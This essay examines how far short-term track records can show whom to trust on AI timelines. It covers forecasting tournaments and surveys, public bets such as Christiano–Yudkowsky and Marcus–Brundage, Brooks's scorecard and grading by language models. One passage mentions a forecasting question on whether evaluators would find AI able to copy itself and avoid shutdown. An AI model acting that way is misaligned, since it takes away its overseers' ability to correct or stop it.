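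The tournament tried another substitute for long-term accuracy by asking participants to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that those who did this best gave much lower estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100 than those who did it worst. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the risk at 0.4 per cent and the worst fifth at 7 per cent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. The paper suggests that people who can predict their opponents' answers probably understand the opposing arguments best.

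Another explanation is that people often guess others' opinions from their own, which works well for someone with typical views and badly for someone with unusual ones. Most participants gave extinction a low probability, so those who did would have found the others' estimates easier to predict, whether or not they understood the arguments better.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 if he hasn't.

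### The 2025 forecasting survey

The 421 people who entered AI Digest's survey at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025 knew more about AI than most. About three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in the field, though usually five years or less. The table uses figures from Epoch AI to show how their forecasts for the end of 2025 turned out. Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how many of these ranges contained it.

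| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
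| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

The medians on RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, while the median on Cybench was 20 points too low. Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. They gave 60 per cent for cybersecurity and 65 per cent for AI acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. They gave only 30 per cent for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and that rating rose too. (A fourth question, on persuasion, was the one the organisers had to void.)

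Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the first group scored an average of −0.014 and the second +0.059. Higher is better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The p-value was 0.39, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

This comparison includes few real sceptics. Half of the participants expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90 per cent expected it by 2040, so most of the "later" group thought it would come in the 2030s. We therefore can't use the survey to compare that group with people who expect it in 2100.

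Forecasters' accuracy also depended on when they answered. OpenAI announced its o3 model shortly after the survey opened, and the best reported FrontierMath score jumped from 2 to about 24 per cent. The median forecast was about 30 per cent too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 per cent too high among those who answered after it.

### Why 149 answers are not 149 tests

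Participants gave 906 ranges for these seven questions, and about 77 per cent of them contained the outcome. That is close to the ideal of 80 per cent, and it would be strong evidence of calibration if each range were a separate test.

However, all 149 people who gave a range for RE-Bench were predicting the same number. If they had been perfectly calibrated and had all given the same range, there would have been an 80 per cent chance that they were all right and a 20 per cent chance that they were all wrong. They actually gave different ranges, so some were right and others were wrong, but the share who were right still depended on a single outcome. If the best score had been 1.6 instead of 1.13, many of them would have been wrong.

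The seven questions provide at most seven outcomes, and fewer independent ones, since most of them depend on AI progress. Many people were wrong about revenue at once because it grew nearly fivefold in a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. So we can't conclude from the 87 per cent on SWE-bench that people were too cautious, or from the 58 per cent on revenue that they are usually overconfident.

Pooling the answers also hides each participant's calibration, which is what we want to know. Each participant gave at most seven ranges, too few to judge how well calibrated that person is. Even if the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated person would have a 15 per cent chance of missing three or more of the seven, and a 21 per cent chance of getting all seven right. Only 35 to 39 per cent of those who answered each question gave a usable range, and they may have been more careful than the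 rest.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who has long researched AI timelines, came third in the survey. In January 2026 she reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before the o3 announcement. Her largest error was her revenue forecast of about $17 billion.

She had the excuse of having misread the question, which asked for December's revenue multiplied by twelve. She thought it meant revenue for the whole year, which came to nearly $17 billion. But she didn't claim the forecast as a success, because she realised she had probably just multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth factor. She suspected the starting figure of about $4.5 billion was too low. Applying her growth factor to the better estimate of $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion,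 still a fifth below the outcome.

In the same post she made forecasts for 2026, including one for the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, where she now works. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of work for a human expert, that it can complete about half the time. The best model at the time had a time horizon of nearly five hours. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave about a 20 per cent chance to more than 40.

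Within weeks she thought this was much too low. A model released in February had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. She guessed in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

A calibrated forecaster should see one outcome in five exceed a limit like her 40 hours, so she could be well calibrated and still make an error of this kind. Such an error also shows how hard it is to use a short record to correct someone's next forecast. A reader who lowered her 2026 forecast because she had been too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025 would have made it worse.

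### Two older records

The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave dates by which they thought various tasks had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked 32 of these tasks six and a half years later. He judged that ten had become feasible, compared with about nine implied by the researchers' median answers. The forecasts' Brier score was initially 0.19.

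He then changed his mind about two tasks, winning at the computer game StarCraft and having an AI explain its own play. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that published his analysis, notes that this raised the score to 0.21. The StarCraft task can't have affected the score, because he had counted the forecast as 50 per cent, which scores 0.25 whether or not the task is achieved. The whole change therefore came from the explanation task, one debatable judgement among 32.

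Levermore found that the researchers would have scored worse if all their dates had been one and a half times as far away (0.27) or one and a half times sooner (0.29), which is modest evidence that they judged the overall pace well. But ten of the 32 tasks, or 31 per cent, had been achieved, and someone who had given every task a 31 per cent chance would also have scored about 0.21. Although nobody could have known that percentage in 2016, the comparison suggests that the researchers were not very good at telling which tasks would come first.

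The researchers scored poorly partly because Levermore rounded most forecasts down to the nearest stated probability. If they gave a task a 10 per cent chance in five years and 50 per cent in ten, he counted it as 10 per cent. Six of the 24 tasks he counted this way had become feasible. A method that estimated the probabilities in between would have given the researchers a better score.

He concluded that the result should make sceptics slightly more willing to trust the researchers' timelines, but he warned that accuracy on the nearer-term questions might not predict accuracy on the longer-term ones.

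Metaculus users have a longer record on AI, but it consists mostly of short-term forecasts. In 2021 the forecaster Charles Dillon looked at 41 resolved questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The users' forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would produce a result that low about 2.5 per cent of the time. The questions weren't fully independent, so the result is weaker evidence of excessive optimism than that figure suggests.

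The users' Brier score was 0.203, slightly worse than the 0.196 they would have scored by giving every event a 27 per cent chance, the share that happened. On 16 questions that asked for a number, the correct answer fell inside the users' 50 per cent range only twice. Eight of the 16 answers showed faster or less safe progress than expected and eight showed slower or safer progress, so the users were overconfident but did not lean consistently either way.

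Critics had called Metaculus's AI forecasts little better than chance. In 2023 Metaculus published its own analysis of 64 yes-or-no questions, on which its forecasts scored 0.207. It replied to the critics that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would score worse than that on these questions nearly a quarter of the time. It also acknowledged that a good record across AI questions doesn't guarantee that any particular forecast will be right. That caution matters most for AGI, because the yes-or-no questions Dillon studied were typically only 77 days from being resolved.

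### Same benchmarks, different conclusions

Good short-term forecasters may disagree about AGI because, like Lifland and Erdil, they draw different conclusions from the same benchmark results.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describe an attempt to find short-term questions that would separate such people. In the spring of 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions, most of them due by 2030, whose answers would change their minds about the risk of AI causing human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity would never recover, before 2100.

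At the end, the median worried participant put the risk at 20 per cent and the median sceptic at 0.12 per cent. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about the near-term economy, and about many AI abilities, were even less useful.

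The groups agreed about much of what might happen before 2100. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would by then outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88 per cent. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of many less intelligent species. A benchmark result next year can't do much to settle this disagreement.

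These participants disagreed more about catastrophe than about timelines. Short-term results may be more useful for judging people who disagree about when AGI will arrive. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI sooner also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. If the two groups' predictions keep differing in this way for several years, one group should build up a better record. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust a group about 2100 if it proves right about AI in 2030.

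### Whether skill lasts in other fields

Forecasts about world politics give some support to the idea that skill lasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, that borders would change. The table combines the three time periods. As before, a lower calibration term and a higher discrimination term are better.

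| Forecasts | Brier score | Calibration term | Discrimination term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons were already somewhat better than the others over five years (0.02 against 0.03), and they kept an advantage over longer periods. Specialists on borders had no advantage, and accuracy fell faster there. Every group was about equally well calibrated. The nuclear specialists were better because they could tell which countries were likely to build a bomb, so a test of calibration alone would have missed their skill.

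The study is small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They made each judgement in about a minute, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues say they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of doing well, and that the period was fairly calm. AGI is a harder case because it has never happened and may arrive during rapid change.

The 1997 forecasters also estimated the risk that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. Specialists put the chance at 11 per cent within 25 years and the other forecasters at 18 per cent, so the specialists scored better when it didn't happen. But over 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same estimates, 40 and 42 per cent. As in the 2022 tournament, knowing who had forecast better so far didn't help in choosing between long-term estimates. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the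 specialists would have scored worse than the others.

In *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, Rich and Tracy (2021) found that professional forecasters who were more accurate about one economic variable or time period tended to be more accurate about others. But some did relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones, so a record from steady years may identify the wrong people to trust if AI progress suddenly accelerates. In *Forecast performance in the ECB SPF*, a study of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, Meyler adds that even large differences in accuracy can be hard to attribute to skill, because they may reflect luck or which survey rounds people answered.

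Public forecasting sites have too few long-term forecasts to show whether people who are accurate in the short term are also accurate in the long term. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* examines 47,548 predictions from the website PredictionBook, of which only 1,369 looked more than five years ahead. These had a better Brier score (0.140) than predictions that looked less than a year ahead (0.162), most likely because people asked easier questions about the distant future. To test whether accuracy carries over, researchers need to compare the same people's short-term and long-term forecasts on similar questions.

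### The case for using the record anyway

The best argument for using short-term scores is that there is little else to use. Few people will ever see enough of their long-term forecasts resolve to build a track record, so *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* calls it partly unavoidable to assume that good short-term forecasters will also do well over the long term. It also cites evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another. Grace and colleagues make a similar case for AI researchers. They see signs that the researchers they surveyed are not accurate forecasters, but still consider them among the people best placed to make informed guesses, provided readers also look at other evidence, such as trends in computing.

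Short-term records deserve some weight, but probably not much. Suppose that, of any two people, the better short-term forecaster is also the better long-term forecaster 60 per cent of the time. If we knew who was better in the short term, the odds would be 1.5 to 1 that the same person was better on AGI. If their scores gave us only a 75 per cent chance of identifying the better short-term forecaster, the odds would fall to about 1.2 to 1. Nobody has measured the true figure for AI, which could be higher or lower than 60 per cent.

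Short-term track records are more useful for identifying bad forecasters than good ones. Someone who repeatedly gives a 99 per cent chance that something will happen within a year, and is repeatedly wrong, will probably be overconfident in their longer forecasts too.

Short-term results can also improve a forecast without showing whom to trust. The AI Futures Project reasoned that if events continue at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, companies will have an "automated coder" in 2028, about a year later than in the scenario. This estimate assumes that the later stages will be delayed in the same proportion as the early ones. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work could accept the 65 per cent figure and still reject the date.

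## Bets, public scorecards and expert panels

Short-term records are easiest to compare when people have answered the same questions, but people who argue about AI rarely have. A bet guarantees at least one shared question, because both sides must agree on the event and the deadline. Some forecasters publish a list of dated predictions and grade it every year, and some researchers survey the same panel of experts every month. All three methods put predictions in writing before the outcome is known, which protects against hindsight bias.

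### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued online about whether AI would advance in a sudden leap. They had trouble finding a near-term event they disagreed about, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave less than an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had given more than 16 per cent.

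The stake was credibility. Christiano treated his own forecast as exactly 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16, so a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or one bit of evidence. If no AI won gold in those four years, the result would favour Christiano by 0.92 to 0.84, or about an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Christiano confirmed that AI had reached gold. In 2022 he had said how much this would change his mind, which people in these debates rarely do. He expected to raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25 per cent to about 40, and his probability of a sudden leap from 30 to 50. Yudkowsky had regarded comparing forecasts in this way as a small first step. He thought the future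 was too hard to predict for him to find many events that he would consider 75 per cent likely and Christiano only 25.

Observers disagreed about how much the medals proved. Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), thought the bet's result was not clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problem. Christiano had given that less than a 4 per cent chance, and neither system solved the sixth problem. But Yudkowsky had given no figure for the hardest problem, so Christiano can't gain credit over him for being right about it. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. A different set of problems could therefore have changed the outcome of the bet, even with the same AI systems.

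Yudkowsky's one-bit gain also depends on how long Christiano spent on his forecast. Christiano at first gave less than 4 per cent to gold by the end of 2025, then doubled this after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. If he had kept to 4 per cent, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked the claim he most disagreed with. When people bet on whichever of many forecasts they disagree about most, they are likely to pick one that somebody made carelessly, so the result can exaggerate the difference in skill. Christiano's final figure was close to the 8.6 per cent that experts gave in the 2022 tournament, so he wasn't unusually sceptical.

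A bet also records opinions at only one moment. Mowshowitz quotes median forecasts for an AI's first Olympiad gold, which moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. Forecasters who updated quickly deserve credit, but a bet made in February 2022 can't show who they were.

### What counted as gold

Even this bet needed a lot of interpretation. Traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a public prediction market tied to the bet, disagreed about whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano said that he would give no partial credit and that a company couldn't try a hundred systems and report only the best.

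The deadline was also ambiguous. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, which might have let a company attempt the July problems in December. Christiano said he would have given that version about 10 per cent, which would have made the ratio 1.6 to 1, or about 0.7 bits. The systems succeeded in July, so the two men didn't have to settle the question.

Other markets on the same contest turned out differently. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* required a system that at least some outsiders could use, and it resolved as No. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, with about $1 million in trades, depended on the organisers of two AI mathematics prizes declaring a winner. Traders later priced a Yes share at a tenth of a cent on the dollar. Someone who correctly expected AI to reach gold-medal standard could have won a bet on the first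 market and lost bets on the other two.

### Marcus against Brundage

On 30 December 2024, the sceptic Gary Marcus made a more ambitious bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

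At these odds, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning, p, satisfies:

2,000p > 20,000(1 − p), so p > 0.91

Marcus should take the bet at any probability below 91 per cent, so we can learn almost nothing about his forecast from his acceptance. He and Brundage warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Even Brundage's 91 per cent is uncertain. Both men have promised to give their money to charity whoever wins, so the bet decides only who chooses the charities, and a person might accept poor odds on those terms to make a public point.

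If we take 91 per cent as Brundage's forecast of his own chance of winning, the outcome will be stronger evidence than the Olympiad result. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. A win for Marcus would favour their forecast over Brundage's by about 9 to 1, and a win for Brundage would favour his by about 5 to 1.

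Three of the tasks are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. Brundage would still lose if AI could do only the other seven. A panel of judges decides whether work reaches those standards. They may also count an untried task as feasible if it would take about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This rule means Brundage won't lose just because a task has no commercial use, but the judges may have to grade something that hasn't happened.

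The only recent count is by one of the bettors, Marcus (2026), who wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* on 2 September that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The count depends heavily on how strictly one reads the tasks. One is to answer questions about a new novel "reliably", and Marcus's main complaint is that AI still makes things up. His count also predates the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came in a form that a computer could check. That proof is relevant to the tenth task, which is to turn published proofs into such a form, but the agreed test requires success on every one of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The judges won't rule until after 2027.

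### Why there are so few bets

A bet needs two willing people, and many offers go unanswered. Marcus says he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars on his AI predictions and got no reply. Some people offer bets partly to make an argument. The writer Freddie deBoer proposed a three-year wager in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, saying this was the only way to make people take scepticism seriously. Declining a bet doesn't show what someone expects to happen, since they may dislike the terms, not gamble or have better uses for the money.

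Long bets also tie up money. A trader who thought the Olympiad market was far too high in 2022 bet it down from 58 to 40 per cent, but complained that this would mostly lock up his funds. If he could earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, a share certain to pay a dollar in ten years would be worth about 61 cents today. A market price of 61 per cent for an event ten years away could therefore come from traders who are sure it will happen.

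Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu tried to reduce this problem in April 2022 with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They proposed tasks such as stacking clean dishes without breaking any, and offered to replace one long bet with a series of two-year contracts. Barnett conceded the next year. He didn't think he had lost yet, but he expected to, and said a win would probably be on a technicality.

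By 2025 Besiroglu was betting on fast progress, staking $250 that AI would be able to write a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, by 2030. The mathematician Daniel Litt staked $750 against it, which made sense if he put the chance below 25 per cent. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Litt conceded in August 2026, less than 18 months later, saying that it still hadn't happened but that he expected it very soon. Conceding early is honest and saves time, but anyone who counts such a bet as resolved is scoring the loser's new forecast rather than the outcome.

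Disputes are easier to prevent than delays, since bettors can name an adjudicator in advance, as they did with Mowshowitz in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. One of those bettors, Michael Vassar, asked the other how winning such bets could change people's minds. A single bet should not change anyone's mind very much. When Christiano suggested that winning the Olympiad bet might double the weight given to Yudkowsky as a forecaster, a commenter replied that an increase of about 5 per cent would be more reasonable, because neither man had studied the question closely. Christiano agreed that doubling was too much to recommend.

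### Betting on the end of the world

An ordinary bet on human extinction is useless to the pessimist, who can never collect. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, avoids this problem by having the optimist pay first. In 2017 he paid Yudkowsky, who will owe him twice as much if there are still humans on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030. Nobody else took such a bet with him until 2026, when Greg Colburn accepted $250 and agreed to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, by the same date.

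For the pessimist, these bets are loans that nobody has to repay if the world ends. Yudkowsky's costs him about 6 per cent a year above inflation, and Colburn's at least 19 per cent. The same is true of a bank loan, which nobody would have to repay after the end of the world, so if Colburn could borrow more cheaply from a bank, he should prefer to do so however likely he thought extinction was. So when people who fear AI decline Caplan's offer, we learn little about how likely they think disaster is.

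Caplan suggests that people who really expected disaster would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to do so. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of extinction by 2030, but someone who puts the chance at 20 per cent has, by their own estimate, an 80 per cent chance of having to repay the debt.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had a related difficulty in settling on a bet. Christiano thought it more likely than Yudkowsky did that the world economy would double over some four-year period before the world ended. He was willing to bet on it, but Yudkowsky could win only once the end was less than four years away, and Christiano called such a late payout unsatisfying. The two also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make some surprising predictions too, but they found no clean disagreement that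 would resolve in time.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Unlike a bet, a public scorecard needs only one person. On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050. He promised to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years and to leave the original text unchanged. Because the list is fixed, neither he nor his critics can quietly drop the predictions that don't suit them.

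Brooks colours a prediction green if it was right, red if the event came sooner than he said and blue if it came later. His second review (Brooks 2020) had five greens and no reds or blues. He published one of his predictions, that academics would be complaining about the limits of deep learning by 2017, after that date had passed.

Brooks's list can show that he was too sceptical, but it can hardly show that he was too optimistic. Of the 18 predictions about cars and transport, 17 say only that something won't happen before a certain year, or won't happen by 2050. Only one, about a city banning parking and human drivers from a sizeable area, also gives a latest date. Someone who thought none of these things would ever happen would have the same record as Brooks on the other 17 until one of them came early. He has said he may eventually use a paler blue for events that still haven't happened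 years after his earliest date. He gave no probabilities, so the colours can't show how well calibrated he is.

Brooks also grades his own predictions, which can affect the result even when they are carefully worded. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would start in a major US city before 2022, even one with fixed stops and "restrictions on weather and time of day". In 2019 the company Waymo began carrying passengers in Chandler, Arizona, with no driver in the car. Brooks didn't count this service. Chandler is a suburb of Phoenix, only approved customers could ride, a person monitored every trip remotely, and the cars didn't run in the rain.

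Most of these objections are reasonable. Brooks had written a year earlier that a service with a human operating the car remotely wouldn't count as driverless. But his prediction explicitly allowed restrictions on weather, so the rain shouldn't have mattered. Brooks also made a bolder prediction, that before 2032 no service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even in part of a major city. Waymo has since opened a service to the public in San Francisco. A grader who allows remote help would mark the bolder prediction wrong, while one who doesn't could still mark it right.

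Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that the *AI 2027* forecasters had graded their own scenario and found progress running at about two-thirds of the pace it described. That grade measures the speed of progress, not how confident the forecasters were. Someone who had been 90 per cent sure of the scenario's pace would get the same grade as someone who thought it was one possibility among many, though only the first would have been badly overconfident.

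### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025 with 339 experts and puts new questions to it every month. It also collects forecasts from superforecasters and members of the public. Panellists don't choose their own questions and must state probabilities or ranges, so each can build a record that is comparable with those of other forecasters.

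In one early result, the typical expert's forecast proved far too low. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score any AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

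However, a reader pointed out that the test section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and each of the previous leaders solved one. A model with a 14 per cent chance of solving each problem would get five or more right about 5 per cent of the time. The question also counts the best score by any model, so a single lucky run would be enough to raise the result. The experts were still very probably too cautious, since forecasters in the 2022 tournament had made the same mistake about several tests.

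Individual forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent by 2030. The institute hopes to find out who was most accurate on questions like this and what those people believe about other topics. The panel's median date for AGI is 2050, which is too far away to help with that.

More questions will help only if their outcomes are reasonably independent, and with 339 people answering them, some will have excellent scores by luck.

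It is also hard to judge panellists who do well by giving high forecasts. Astral Codex Ten notes that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came in November. Some experts think such misses amount to one large error about the pace of AI, and that this error needn't continue. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting a little works badly for AI, and that reasoning from a big idea works better.

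Panellists with high forecasts may only have been lucky about the pace, if the first group is right, or they may have a better method, if the second is. A few years of slower progress would help to distinguish these explanations, because panellists with a better method should lower their forecasts, while those who always guess high would not.

### Questions that nobody can resolve

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have also looked for ways to reward good forecasts of events that nobody can check in time. In reciprocal scoring, organisers form two groups of skilled forecasters and reward the members of each for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to weigh the evidence honestly, a person's best guess at its median should be close to their own estimate of the truth. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this on questions with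 known answers and found that people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes.

The main objection is that the method rewards agreement. Suppose Hana puts the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 20 per cent but expects the other group's median to be 1 per cent. She can expect the best score if she answers 1 per cent, but then the organisers won't learn her real opinion, right or wrong. And if both groups make the same mistake, their scores won't reveal it.

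The Olympiad forecasts show how reciprocal scoring can rank forecasters in the wrong order. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold medal by July 2025. Scored against that figure, a person who said 50 per cent would have had a squared error of 0.23, and a person who said 2 per cent would have had almost none. AI did win gold by then, so their squared errors against the outcome were 0.25 and 0.96, and the first person's forecast was better. Reciprocal scoring is more trustworthy on subjects where forecasters have already learned from many outcomes. It is therefore least trustworthy for AGI and extinction, even though those are the subjects where people most need a substitute for an outcome.

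Conditional forecasts may be easier to test. Astral Codex Ten describes the institute's experiment with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to check AI systems' forecasts of what each choice would cause. They can't do this with a government policy. But it is unclear how well skill at forecasting a game carries over to the real world.

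### Grading by machine

Finding and grading old predictions takes a lot of work, which is one reason few people have complete track records. Language models can now do much of this work. In a study from January 2026, a language model resolved 1,499 forecasting questions, and a check of 100 of its answers found four errors. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could plausibly be between 1 and 10 per cent.

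An error rate of 4 per cent hardly matters for someone who says 60 or 70 per cent, but it matters a lot for people who are nearly certain. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives many events a 99 per cent chance, about 95 per cent of them will appear to come true after grading:

0.99 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 0.04 ≈ 0.95

A forecaster will look overconfident if the model grading her forecasts marks correct ones wrong. On the logarithmic score, one such mistake on a 99.9 per cent forecast adds a penalty of about ten bits. People should therefore check the most confident misses by hand before drawing conclusions from them.

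Forecasters have started using AI to grade their own predictions about AI. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. For each of five subjects, from playing games to mathematics, the forecaster had given an easier task about an 80 per cent chance and a harder one about 20 per cent. Two AI models did much of the scoring. The forecaster had thought a prediction about a mathematics journal had clearly come true, but found it more ambiguous on review.

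Faster grading doesn't make vague predictions clearer, but a model could grade each prediction twice, on the strictest reasonable reading and on the most generous, and report both results. For Kurzweil's 2009 predictions, this would show how much of the gap between his own score and the volunteers' came from the wording. A model could also, with little effort, apply both readings to everything a commentator has said about AI, so that nobody has to choose the examples.
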